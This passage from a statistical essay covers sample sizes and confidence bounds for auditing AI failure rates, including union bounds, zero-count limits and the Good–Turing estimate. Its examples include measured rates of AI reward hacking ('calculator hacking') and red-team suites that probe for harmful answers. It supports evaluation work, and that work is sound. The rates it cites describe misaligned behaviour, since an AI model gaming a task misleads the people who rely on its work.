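We can treat the labeled sample as a table with one row per output, one column per failure type, and a 1 wherever an output shows that type. The Chernoff bound applies to one column at a time and requires the entries in that column to be independent. The union bound then adds the chances of a miss across the columns, and it holds however the columns are related.

The guarantee requires only the rows to be independent, so two failure types can overlap, exclude each other or have a more complicated relationship. For example, an answer that invents a source might also count as concealing uncertainty, and an auditor can enter it in both columns.

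Phillips (2012), in *Chernoff-Hoeffding Inequality and Applications*, shows that the union bound requires almost no extra draws when the events are independent, even though it ignores all information about overlap. If each of M independent estimates misses with probability γ, all of them succeed with probability (1 − γ)ᴹ, or about exp(−γM). To keep the chance of any miss at or below δ, γ can then be at most ln(1/(1 − δ))/M. For δ = 0.05 and M = 20, this allows each type a miss probability of 0.256%, compared with 0.25% under the union bound. In the running example, an auditor who knew that the 20 types were independent would save about 3,000 of the 802,000 draws.

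Heavy overlap between failure types reduces the sample the auditor needs. If all 20 types always occur in the same outputs, they amount to one type, and 443,000 draws are enough. If they form five groups of four, with perfect overlap inside each group, the auditor needs 636,000. The auditor can use these smaller figures only if they know about the overlap before choosing the sample size. Even with heavy overlap, the union bound never adds more draws than the difference between the figures for one type and M types.

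### Why unrelated types need the logarithm

Suppose that 1,000 unrelated types all have a prevalence of exactly 1 in 10,000, and the auditor draws 50,000 outputs. Each type has a probability of exp(−5), or 0.7%, of being missing from the sample, and a missing type breaks the guarantee because its estimate is zero. With 1,000 types, about seven will be missing on average, and the chance that none is missing is about 0.1%.

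The expected number of missing types is M exp(−np₀). When np₀ is below ln M, this number is more than 1, and at least one type is missing in more than 63% of samples. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 60,000 draws for 20 unrelated types and 99,000 for 1,000. No analysis of the sample proportions can remove the dependence on ln M, because a missing type always has a sample proportion of zero.

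The argument about missing types does not involve ε, so it doesn't show whether the logarithm and the factor 1/ε² must multiply each other. A *reverse Chernoff bound*, which gives a minimum chance of a large error, shows that they must when M is large, so the sample has to grow in proportion to ln M/(ε²p₀). *Local Glivenko-Cantelli* (Cohen and Kontorovich, 2023) uses a version by Klein and Young. When ε and p are at most one half and ε²np is at least 3, the count is at least (1 + ε)np with probability at least exp(−9ε²np). Among M unrelated types at the floor, the expected number of misses therefore stays above 1 until n reaches about ln M/(9ε²p₀). This threshold is useless for setting a budget, because its constant is 27 times smaller than the one in the sample-size formula.

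### Absolute error for an unlimited number of types

Cohen and Kontorovich's main results concern a different quantity, the largest absolute error among all the types. The classical bound on its average is √(ln(M + 1)/n), up to a constant. This bound holds for any prevalences, but it grows with M and becomes infinite for an infinite list of types. Cohen and Kontorovich looked for bounds that depend on the prevalences instead of M. Their title refers to the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, a classical result on when sample frequencies approach the true ones for many events at once. "Local" means that the answer depends on the particular population.

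Put the types in order from the most common to the rarest, and let p(j) be the prevalence of the jth. With all prevalences at most one half, Cohen and Kontorovich define two quantities:

S = the largest value of p(j) · ln(j + 1)

T = the largest value of ln(j + 1) / ln(1/p(j))

They prove that, if T is finite, the average of the largest absolute error is at most a constant times

√(S/n) + T ln(n)/n

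for any n above about 20. M does not appear, and the bound holds under any dependence between types. If T is infinite and the types are independent, the largest error never shrinks to zero. An infinite list of independent types with a prevalence of 50% each is an example. However large the sample, some type on the list will appear in every single output, and its estimate will be 100%.

The bound stays finite for an infinite list of failure types only if prevalences fall fast enough along the list. Suppose the most common type has a prevalence of 1%, the second half of 1%, the third a third of 1%, and so on forever. Then S is 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.0069, which is set by the first type alone, and T is 1. Both are finite even though the list is infinite.

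These bounds are compatible with the argument about missing types because they limit absolute error, while that argument concerns relative error. A type that is missing from the sample has a relative error of 100%, but its absolute error equals its prevalence, which may be one in a billion. In the example, with 802,000 draws and leaving out the constant, √(S/n) is about 0.9 per 10,000. For the most common type, that is a relative error of about 1%. The hundredth type has a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, so the same error is nearly as large as the rate itself. Its expected count of 80 gives a much more informative relative standard error of 11%. An auditor who cares about rare failures therefore can't use these bounds to avoid accounting for the number of types.

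*Tight Bounds for Local Glivenko-Cantelli* (Blanchard and Voráček, 2023) determines the average largest absolute error for independent types up to constant factors. It also disproves Cohen and Kontorovich's conjecture that the ln(n) factor in their bound was unnecessary, by giving lists of prevalences for which any bound built from S and T needs that factor.

Their result can also be used to check the union bound. For M independent types that all have prevalence q, the largest absolute error is on the order of √(q ln(M + 1)/n) once n exceeds ln(M + 1)/(2.718q), which is about 11,000 draws for 20 types at the floor. Because all the types have the same prevalence, dividing by q gives the largest relative error, √(ln(M + 1)/(nq)). Setting that equal to ε gives n = ln(M + 1)/(ε²q), which has the same form as the union-bound formula. The logarithm disappears only when the types have very different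 prevalences and the auditor measures absolute error.

### What correlation changes

Blanchard and Voráček's upper limit also holds when the types are correlated, but it can then be far too high. For example, when every type appears in exactly the same outputs, the largest error is the error of a single binomial count. They show that no better limit is possible from the prevalences alone, so any improvement has to use information about how the types overlap.

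Blanchard, Cohen and Kontorovich (2024) showed in *Correlated Binomial Process* that when every pair of failure types is negatively correlated, the largest absolute error in the estimated rates is on average at least a quarter of what it would be for independent types with the same prevalences. Assigning each output to at most one category makes the categories negatively correlated, so an auditor who does this should plan as if they were independent.

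Positive correlation between failure types can greatly reduce the error, but measuring it pair by pair isn't enough to tell whether it does. Blanchard and colleagues construct two infinite families of types with identical prevalences and an identical overlap for every pair. In one family the largest error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, while in the other it approaches 50 percentage points. This can happen even when the overlaps of every three types match too. An auditor who has only a table of pairwise overlaps therefore can't always tell how loose the union bound is.

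Counting how many failure types are really distinct gives partial answers. The distance between two types is the share of outputs that show exactly one of them. A *covering number* is the smallest number of representative types such that every type is within a chosen distance of a representative. For the largest error to shrink to zero, this number must be finite at every distance. A stronger condition, which limits how fast the number grows as the distance shrinks, is sufficient. Finding a condition that is both necessary and sufficient is still an open problem.

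These distances are also unsuited to relative error when failures are rare. If fabricating a court case and explaining how to make a poison each occurred in 1 in 10,000 outputs, and never in the same output, the distance between them would be only 0.0002. They would count as almost the same failure because 99.98% of outputs show neither.

Other estimators can sometimes succeed where the sample proportion fails. Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025), in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*, give the example of the infinite list of independent types with a prevalence of 50%. An auditor who knows in advance that this is the only possible list can report 50% for every type and be right. The paper proves that an estimator with vanishing absolute error exists whenever a countable set of candidate lists can approximate every possible list of prevalences to any chosen accuracy. Auditors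 seldom have such prior knowledge about a new model, and the theorem gives no sample size.

### Unequal shares

The shares of the error probability don't have to be equal. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) states the union bound with a separate share for each event, and only the sum matters. This helps an auditor who sets different floors for different failure types.

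Suppose that one of the 20 types has a floor of 1 in 10,000 and the other 19 have a floor of 1 in 1,000. If each type gets an equal share of the 5%, the rare type alone requires 802,000 draws. But at 443,000 draws, the combined chance of a miss among the 19 more common types is below one in a hundred trillion. The auditor can therefore give the rare type nearly all of the 5%, and the other 19 barely increase the required sample.

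Shares can also reflect how much a mistake matters. An auditor might give 2.5% of the 5% to one type that needs a narrower interval and divide the rest among the other 19, which then have wider intervals at any given sample size. If all 20 have the same floor, each of the 19 gets a share of 0.13%, and the sample grows to 879,000.

In either case, the auditor has to choose the shares before seeing the counts. The proof no longer applies if the auditor afterwards moves error probability towards the types with awkward estimates.

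### Stopping rules for several types

Huber's scheme of sampling until the kth failure works for M types if each type gets an error probability of δ/M. For 20 types, this raises the required number of failures per type from 17 to 52. Each type's estimate uses only the outputs up to its own 52nd failure.

For a type at the floor, the 52nd failure comes after 520,000 draws on average. If all 20 types are at the floor and unrelated, the slowest takes about 660,000 draws, compared with 387,000 for the exact fixed plan. Fixing the sample size in advance therefore clearly takes fewer draws when several types are near the floor. But if every type has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the scheme needs only about 66,000 draws, leaving most of the sampling budget unused.

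An auditor who wants to check the results more than once can treat each combination of a failure type and a planned check as a separate estimate. Twenty types and ten checks make 200 estimates, for which the Chernoff formula gives 1.08 million draws. The auditor can also split the error probability over every possible sample size. *Adaptive Sampling for Estimating Multiple Probability Distributions* (2019) gives the tth draw a share proportional to 1/t², which works because the sum of 1/t² over all t is finite (π²/6). For the 20 types in the running example, this takes about 4.5 million draws, nearly six times as many as a single check. Ten well-spaced checks are a much better choice for most audits, and confidence sequences with tighter proofs are available for the rest.

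### Whether all the estimates need to hold together

Many decisions do not need every estimate to be right. Suppose that 20 product teams each use one of the rates to decide whether to fix one failure. If each estimate has a 5% chance of missing, then on average one of the 20 teams will work from an estimate that misses. The company may find that acceptable, in which case 153,000 draws are enough. The simultaneous guarantee would require 234,000 more draws and add protection that no single team uses.

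An auditor can also choose a guarantee in between, which allows a few of the bounds to fail. *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021) does this when combining many frequency estimates into one average. If 100 events each have a probability of at most 1%, the chance that five or more happen is at most 20%, because the individual probabilities add up to at most 100% and that sum counts every sample with five or more events at least five times. By the same reasoning, an auditor who tolerates one bad estimate out of 20 can double every share to 0.5%, which lowers the Chernoff figure from 802,000 to 719,000. Tolerating four lowers it to 609,000. These reductions are small for the same reason that adding failure types requires only a slightly larger sample.

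The simultaneous guarantee matters most when someone picks out a failure type after seeing the results. A safety report usually highlights the most common failure, or the one that changed most since the last model. Selecting types this way favors the estimates with the largest errors.

Suppose that 20 unrelated failure types each have a true prevalence of 1 in 10,000, and the auditor draws 153,000 outputs, enough to estimate the rate of any one type. The sample should contain about 15.3 failures of each type, but the highest of the 20 counts averages 23, so the type with the most failures looks about 50% more common than it is. In more than half of samples, the highest estimate is at least 50% too high, even though the auditor has counted every failure correctly.

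With a simultaneous guarantee, the auditor can choose which failure type to report for any reason, because if all 20 intervals contain their true rates, so does the reported one. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* applies this to testers who try many cut-offs on the same data and report the most favorable one. The tester fixes the list of cut-offs before seeing the data and calculates an exact binomial bound for each, with an error probability that shrinks as the list gets longer. The bound for the best cut-off is then valid, although looser than if the tester had considered only that cut-off.

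The same sample can also be used both to choose failure types and to estimate their rates. *Efficient Learning of Truncated Boolean Product Distributions* (2026) uses a Chernoff and union bound to screen a long list of candidate patterns, keeping those whose sample rate is at least three quarters of a floor. With high probability, the screen keeps every pattern above the floor and drops every pattern below half of it. The estimates are accurate for all the eligible candidates at once, so no fresh sample is needed after screening. For 20 failure types and a floor of 1 in 10,000, the exponent in that proof would require about 1.9 million draws, because distinguishing a rate at the floor from one at three quarters of it takes a relative error smaller than 50%.

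Picking out the largest change over time is also a selection. An auditor who measures 20 types in two different months has 40 estimates, and the largest change could come from an error in either month. Bounding the error in all 40 at once takes 885,000 draws per month by the Chernoff formula. A very large change still stands out after any such adjustment. Among the forecasts by Williams and colleagues, calculator hacking had the most striking gap, with a measured rate 21 times the forecast. The measured rate rests on about 246 cases, so its margin of error is about 13% on its own and 19% after adjusting for 20 types. Sampling error in the measured rate cannot explain a factor of 21.

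### Intervals for 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues estimated many rates from one random sample of conversations from a single week in December 2025, and their published figures show how much difference a simultaneous guarantee would make. A model rated each relevant conversation for three kinds of potential harm to the user's autonomy. "Reality distortion" means that the assistant could lead the user to false beliefs. "Value judgment distortion" means that the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, and "action distortion" means that the user hands over personal decisions. The model also rated four circumstances that could make such harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability.

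Each of these seven ratings could be mild, moderate or severe, which makes 21 rates. Three more rates cover conversations with signs that a distortion had actually happened, so the study estimated 24 rates. The ratings are not independent, because a conversation can't be both mild and severe on the same scale, and severe vulnerability or attachment tends to come with more potential for distortion. The union bound holds under both kinds of dependence without requiring a model of either.

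Anthropic gives the severe rates as roughly 1 in 1,300 for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. The paper's error bar for each rate is a separate 95% Wilson interval. The margins below come from the normal approximation, which is accurate enough for counts this large. They extend 1.96 standard errors each way for a separate interval, 2.39 for three simultaneous intervals and 3.08 for 24.

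| Severe rating | Rate | Conversations | Separate margin | Margin for these three together | Margin for all 24 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | 710 | 7.3% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 250 | 12.4% | 15.1% | 19.5% |

For action distortion, the separate Wilson interval runs from about 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 5,300. As one of 24 simultaneous intervals, it would run from about 1 in 7,300 to 1 in 4,900. Since the union bound ignores overlap, the margin needed to cover all 24 rates at once is between 12.4% and 19.5%. Anthropic also charted three rates for each of 11 conversation topics. Including those 33 rates would raise the margin for action distortion only to 21%.

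The paper's interval for actual action distortion would widen from 0.016%–0.021% to 0.015%–0.022%. The study found no cases of actual value judgment distortion, so that rate needs an upper limit instead of a margin around the estimate.

Most of the study's conclusions still hold with the wider intervals. Severe reality distortion is still clearly more common than severe value judgment distortion, with about 1,050 to 1,260 conversations against 630 to 800. Some closer rankings become less certain. Severe dependence, at 1 in 2,500, appeared in about 600 conversations. Its separate interval (550 to 650) is entirely below the one for severe value judgment distortion (660 to 770), but their simultaneous intervals (525 to 675 and 630 to 800) overlap. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the rates are equal, and a direct test of the difference would be more sensitive, but comparing the error bars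 by eye isn't a reliable way to rank these two.

Sample size was not the main weakness of this study. By the Chernoff formula, 1.5 million independent conversations are enough to estimate the rates of about 6,700 types, each within 50%, if every type occurs in at least 1 in 10,000 conversations. The rarest of the 21 rated levels, moderate authority projection at about 1 in 8,500, has a simultaneous margin of only 23%. These margins do not account for the grading model's mistakes, which are why Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

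## Failure types that never appear in the sample

Sharma and colleagues found no signs of actual value judgment distortion in the 1.5 million Claude conversations, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the rate were one in a million, 22% of samples this size would contain no cases, rising to 86% if the rate were one in 10 million. When a failure type does not appear in the sample, the auditor can report a *zero-count bound*, an upper limit on its prevalence.

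### The rule of three

If a failure has prevalence p, the chance that n independent draws contain none is

P(K = 0) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

This chance falls as p rises. The upper limit with confidence 1 − δ is the prevalence at which it equals δ, because any higher prevalence would have produced at least one failure with probability above 1 − δ. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For the Claude conversations, the limit is 1 in 500,000, and it covers only distortion that would have left signs in the conversation.

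The rule of three gives a slightly high limit for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports a control test in which none of 20 components triggered a signal. The exact upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 13.9%, compared with 15% from the rule of three. The tolerance, set in advance, was 20%, so the test passed. The paper claims only that the false-alarm rate is bounded for components sampled in this way, and explicitly does not claim that the evaluator has no false positives.

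Some published limits use 3.7/n instead. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the exact two-sided interval to the chance that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. A two-sided interval reserves half of δ for errors in each direction, so its upper limit after a zero count is ln(2/δ)/n. The lower limit after a zero count is zero, however large the sample. To get a positive lower limit, Nazeri and colleagues search the model's possible answers for harmful ones and add up the model's exact probabilities for them.

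The true rate can be far below the limit of 3/n, so the limit is not an estimate of the rate. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the limit is 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in a million. Drug regulators tell companies to use this limit for side effects that are first discovered after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the resulting frequency labels can make such side effects look more common than they are.

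### Seeing each of 20 types at least once

In the running example, a failure type at the floor of 1 in 10,000 appears three times on average in 30,000 draws, so the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But with 20 unrelated types at the floor, 64% of samples miss at least one type.

The union bound fixes this by allowing each type a chance of δ/M of being missing. Setting exp(−np₀) equal to δ/M gives

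n = ln(M/δ)/p₀

which is about 60,000 draws for 20 types. The same calculation gives an upper limit for all the unseen types at once. Let L = ln(M/δ)/n. The statement that every unseen type has a prevalence of at most L is false only if some type above L is missing. Each such type is missing with probability below exp(−nL), which is δ/M, and there are at most M of them. The limit therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ, however the types are related.

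The table gives this limit in cases per 100,000 outputs, at 95% confidence.

| Outputs in the sample | One type | 20 types | 1,000 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| 60,000 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| 802,000 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

Estimating all 20 rates to within 50% takes 802,000 draws by the Chernoff formula, 13 times as many as seeing each type once. Nearly all of that increase comes from the factor 3/ε², which is 12 when ε is 0.5. The exact calculation gives 387,000. A single sighting leaves the rate very uncertain, since one failure in 60,000 outputs gives an exact 95% interval from about 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 10,800.

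Williams and colleagues required ten sightings of each new kind of misbehaviour instead of one, which makes the lowest detectable prevalence roughly four times as high.

The larger sample also gives a tighter upper bound on the prevalence of types that never appear. If one of the 20 types is absent from all 802,000 outputs, the auditor can put its prevalence below about 1 in 134,000, far under the floor.

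### Why the correction has to include the types that appeared

If the sample contains 19 of the 20 types, the bound for the missing type is still 6/n. Reporting 3/n on the grounds that only one zero-count bound is now necessary breaks the guarantee.

Suppose that 20 unrelated types each have a prevalence just above 1 in 10,000, and the auditor draws 30,000 outputs. In 38% of samples, exactly one type is missing. The auditor then corrects for one type and reports an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, which is too low. The procedure is supposed to err in at most 5% of samples, but it errs in at least 38% because any of the 20 types could have been missing and the auditor corrected for only one.

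*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the data can validly reduce the correction. It focuses on the *maximum unseen probability*, the largest prevalence among the types that did not appear. An upper limit on this maximum is also an upper limit on the prevalence of every unseen type. In the paper's model, each sampled unit either shows or does not show each category, as in an audit, and the categories are independent.

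Their bound replaces M with an effective number of types:

M_eff = the sum of (1 − p̂)ᵇ over all M types

Here p̂ is each type's sample proportion and b is a number that grows slowly with the sample, such as ln n. An unseen type contributes 1 to the sum. A type that appears in half the units contributes almost nothing. The upper limit is then approximately

ln((M_eff + a)/δ) / (n − b)

where a is an allowance for sampling error in M_eff, equal to b√((M/n) ln(1/δ′)). The extra δ′ is the chance that this allowance is too small, so the confidence level is 1 − δ − δ′.

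The reduction is worthwhile when many categories are common, as they may be in a wildlife survey, but it is almost zero for rare AI failures. With 100,000 outputs, b is about 11.5. The most common failure that Williams and colleagues measured, at 0.32% of answers, would contribute 0.96 to the sum, so 20 types no more common than that would have an effective number of at least 19.3. A larger b would shrink the contributions of common types further, but the allowance a grows in proportion to b and cancels the gain. An auditor of rare failures may as well use ln(M/δ)/n.

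Colombi and colleagues also prove that if m types are unseen, no upper limit that is valid for every possible set of prevalences can always be of smaller order than ln(m/δ)/n. The proof uses a group of types that share one prevalence and assumes that every other type appears in every unit. The maximum unseen probability is then either zero or the shared prevalence, which makes the smallest valid limit easy to calculate. For 20 independent types in such a group, a limit fixed in advance must be at least 5.97/n at 95% confidence, compared with 5.99/n from the union bound.

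The exact length of the list matters little. Colombi and colleagues simulated 1,000 units with 5,000 true categories, then added imaginary categories to the list. The first 1,000 hardly changed their bound, which rose noticeably only after they added more than 10,000. An auditor who is unsure whether there are 20 types or 40 can assume 40, which raises ln(M/δ)/n by about 12%.

### Lists with no end

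Sometimes nobody can list every type that could occur. Geneticists have this problem with mutations in tumours, and the New Zealand Ministry of Health had a milder form of it with cancer types. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) describes the ministry's data for Māori women and girls under 30, who had 58 new cancer cases in 2006. The cases covered 37 of the 75 types in the study. The other 38 could still occur, and there are many more than 75 types of cancer.

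A limit can be set without knowing how many types there are, because each case belongs to exactly one type and the shares therefore add up to 100%. At most 1/L types can have a share of L or more, and each of those is missing from the sample with probability at most exp(−nL). The chance that any of them is missing is therefore at most exp(−nL)/L. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for L gives the limit. Painsky reaches nearly the same limit by a different method and shows that no fixed limit can be appreciably smaller. For the 58 cancer cases the limit is about 8.9%, compared with 12.6% from ln(M/δ)/n with M = 75.

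With larger samples, this method helps only when the list is very long. For 100,000 outputs with one label each, the method's limit is 12 per 100,000, and ln(M/δ)/n is smaller than that for any list of up to about 8,000 labels.

An output can show several failure types at once, or none, so the prevalences in an audit can add up to any total. Colombi and colleagues prove that, as a result, no limit on the prevalence of unseen types that is fixed in advance can work for an endless list of types. To show why the usual derivation fails, they use m types with a prevalence of 50% each. Each type has a 1/2ⁿ chance of being missing from n draws. But if the types are independent and m is much larger than 2ⁿ, at least one will almost certainly be missing, despite its prevalence of 50%.

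An auditor would notice such a population immediately, because an average output would show m/2 failure types, so a limit that uses the data can succeed. Let S be the sum of all the prevalences, which is also the average number of failure types per output. At most S/L types can have a prevalence of L or more, so the chance that any of them is missing from the sample is at most S·exp(−nL)/L. The auditor doesn't know S, but can estimate it by Ŝ, the total number of failure marks in the sample divided by n.

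Colombi and colleagues spend a small part of the error probability, β, on an upper limit for S:

S* = (√(ln(1/β)/(2n)) + √(ln(1/β)/(2n) + Ŝ))²

They then use the remaining δ − β for the unseen types. Suppose 100,000 outputs have 1,000 failure marks in total, so Ŝ is 0.01. With β = 0.00001, S* is 0.0116, and their formula gives a limit of 8.1 per 100,000 for every unseen type on a list of any length. Their lower bound is 7.4 per 100,000, leaving out a remainder that becomes negligible in large samples. Allowing an endless list thus loosens the limit only modestly, as long as S is finite. If S is infinite and the types are independent, every output shows infinitely many types, and no sample could cover all the important ones.

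This limit can be the better choice even for a finite list. Colombi and colleagues suggest using it when S is below about (M/n)·ln(20M). In this example, that means a list of more than about 130 types.

The formula for S* assumes that failure types occur independently, but they often occur together. If a few outputs carry most of the marks, Ŝ is less certain than the formula implies. The rest of the argument holds under any dependence between types.

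### The largest unseen type and the total of all unseen types

The *missing mass* is the sum of the prevalences of all unseen types. When each output has exactly one label, it is the chance that the next output will have a label the auditor has never seen. The standard estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, is the number of labels that appeared exactly once, divided by the sample size n.

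This works because a label with prevalence p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all labels and dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Since (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that a label is missing from n − 1 draws, this sum is the average missing mass of a sample one draw smaller.

If 30 labels appear exactly once in 100,000 outputs, the estimated missing mass is 30 per 100,000. That total could come from ten unseen failures with a prevalence of 3 in 100,000 each, or from 30,000 failures with a prevalence of one in 100 million each. Each of the ten might deserve a fix before release, but nobody could usefully work through a list of 30,000. The maximum unseen probability is 3,000 times higher in the first case, even though the missing mass is the same.

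The guarantees for the missing mass are also weak at low rates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the Good–Turing estimate to study facts that appear only once in training data, gives a bound due to McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ)/n)

of the true missing mass. For 802,000 outputs and 95% confidence, this is 0.57%, or 57 times the floor in the running example. Reducing it to the floor would take about 2.6 billion outputs.

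That bound concerns absolute error, and no general guarantee is possible for relative error. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that for every estimator of the missing mass, there is some population where the relative error fails to shrink, however large the sample grows. The proof arranges labels in pairs, each with half the probability of the pair before it. Within a pair, one label has a quarter of the probability and the other has three quarters, but we don't know which is which. There is always some chance that the sample includes the first label of a certain pair and nothing beyond it. The sample then looks the same whichever label is rarer, but the missing mass is 1.4 times as large in one case as in the other. The Good–Turing estimate achieves a small relative error when prevalences fall slowly along the list, as in a power law,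 so an auditor who wants relative precision must assume something about the shape of the list.

When to stop sampling depends on whether the stopping rule uses the missing mass or the maximum unseen probability. Ecologists often stop once the estimated missing mass falls below 1%. Colombi and colleagues compared this rule with stopping once their limit on the maximum unseen probability fell below 0.5%. They simulated 1,500 species and ran each scenario 200 times. When every species occurred at 0.6% of sites, the missing-mass rule left at least one species unseen in every run, while the rules based on the maximum did so in at most 0.5% of runs. When a few species were common and most were very rare, the missing-mass rule missed no species that occurred at more than 0.5% of sites, but it needed far more samples than the rules based on the maximum.

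The missing-mass rule is also vulnerable to errors that create false categories, each seen only once. These errors keep the estimate high, and if they make up at least 1% of recorded sightings, the rule never ends sampling.

The proof for the maximum unseen probability assumes a sample size chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover an auditor who stops when a data-dependent limit looks low enough. The simulated error rates suggest that stopping this way has little effect here. The problem doesn't arise with a fixed list of failure types, because ln(M/δ)/n depends only on n and the auditor can calculate the stopping point before starting.

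### Clean red-team results

A red-team suite is a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If a model passes, meaning it gives no harmful answers, the developer may present this as evidence that the model is safe. Kaur calculates the probability that a model with a given harm rate would pass by luck, which is again (1 − p)ⁿ, and calls it the probability of false certification. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of passing StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 prompts.

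The table applies the formula to three suite sizes from Kaur's review and to the sample of 30,000 from the running example.

| Prompts | Passes at 1 in 100 | Passes at 1 in 1,000 | Passes at 1 in 10,000 | 95% limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 1 in 105 |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | below 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 1 in 701 |
| 30,000 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 5.0% | 1 in 10,000 |

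At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a suite needs about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of false certification below 5%, and about 4,600 to bring it below 1%. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

Kaur also argues against dismissing these suites. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts bring the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. A clean result can then be strong evidence. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 1 in 200 as at 1 in 100. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, and almost equally likely at 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000.

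Kaur concludes from this that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. That is correct, but both results are evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is also fewer than expected. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, one failure is evidence for the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

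The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the two rates equally likely, a clean result justifies release only if it is at least 100 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher rate. That takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

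Skilled attackers can produce stronger evidence with fewer trials. Kaur imagines a campaign in which an expert adapts each attempt to the model's previous answers. If such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, an unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, the ratio is only 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. Calculating these ratios requires knowing how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report that success rate.

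### Smoothing a zero count

If a forecast is zero and the measured rate is not, the forecast is wrong by an infinite factor. Williams and colleagues avoided this by replacing K/n with (K + ½)/(n + 1) before calculating the factors by which their forecasts missed. Adding a small constant to a count is called smoothing, and it goes back to Laplace, who added 1.

Smoothing makes the ratio finite without adding any information about the rate. After a zero count, the smoothed estimate is about 0.5/n, whatever the true prevalence. It is within 50% of the truth only if the true prevalence is between 1/(3n) and 1/n. But a zero count is compatible with a true prevalence anywhere from zero to about 3/n, so the auditor cannot tell whether the estimate is that close. With 700,000 outputs, the smoothed estimate is 0.7 per million. If the true rate is 1 per million, the relative error is only 29%. If the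 true rate is one in 100 million, the estimate is about 70 times too high.

Comparisons between two smoothed rates can be just as arbitrary. If a failure is absent from both a forecast sample of 100,000 and a later sample of 700,000, the smoothed rates differ by a factor of seven only because the sample sizes differ. If two samples of equal size contain zero and 12 failures, the smoothed rates differ by a factor of 25 when ½ is added to each count and by a factor of 13 when 1 is added. Williams and colleagues did not use smoothed ratios in their main hypothesis tests, which scored each forecast by the probability of the raw counts under that forecast.

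The raw counts can still show that a rate has changed. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* criticizes medical researchers who conclude that a study was too small because one group had no events and they could not calculate a ratio with an ordinary confidence interval. If two equally large samples came from populations with the same failure rate, each of the 12 failures would be about equally likely to fall in either sample, and the chance that all 12 would fall in the second would be about 1 in 4,096. An auditor with these counts has strong evidence that the failure became more common, but no reliable estimate of how many times more common it became.

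## Failure types and subgroups defined after looking at the sample

The simultaneous guarantee lets an auditor highlight whichever of the 20 listed types looks most interesting, but only if the list was written before anyone read the sample. In practice, people often read the failures first, notice that several share a feature, and name it as a new type. Because they use the same sample to define the type and to count it, the count tends to be too high. The zero-count bounds for endless lists do not help, because they cover only types that do not appear in the sample.

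### How a coincidence becomes a category

Suppose a model invents a source in 1 answer in 1,000. Its answers cover 300 equally common topics, and it is equally likely to invent a source on any of them. An auditor draws 100,000 answers, finds about 100 invented sources, and notices that three of them concern beekeeping. The auditor adds "invents sources about beekeeping" to the report, with an estimated prevalence of 3 in 100,000.

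The true prevalence is 1 in 300,000, nine times lower. The exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000, which excludes the true rate of 0.33. If the auditor had chosen beekeeping in advance, this result would have been very unlikely, since any given topic has three or more inventions in only 0.5% of samples. But at least one of the 300 topics reaches three in about 76% of samples, and the auditor would have named whichever topic it was.

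The union bound adds up the chances of a miss over the listed types, and beekeeping was not one of them. Adding it afterwards as type 21 and dividing the error probability by 21 doesn't make the bound valid, because any of the other 299 topics could have become type 21 instead.

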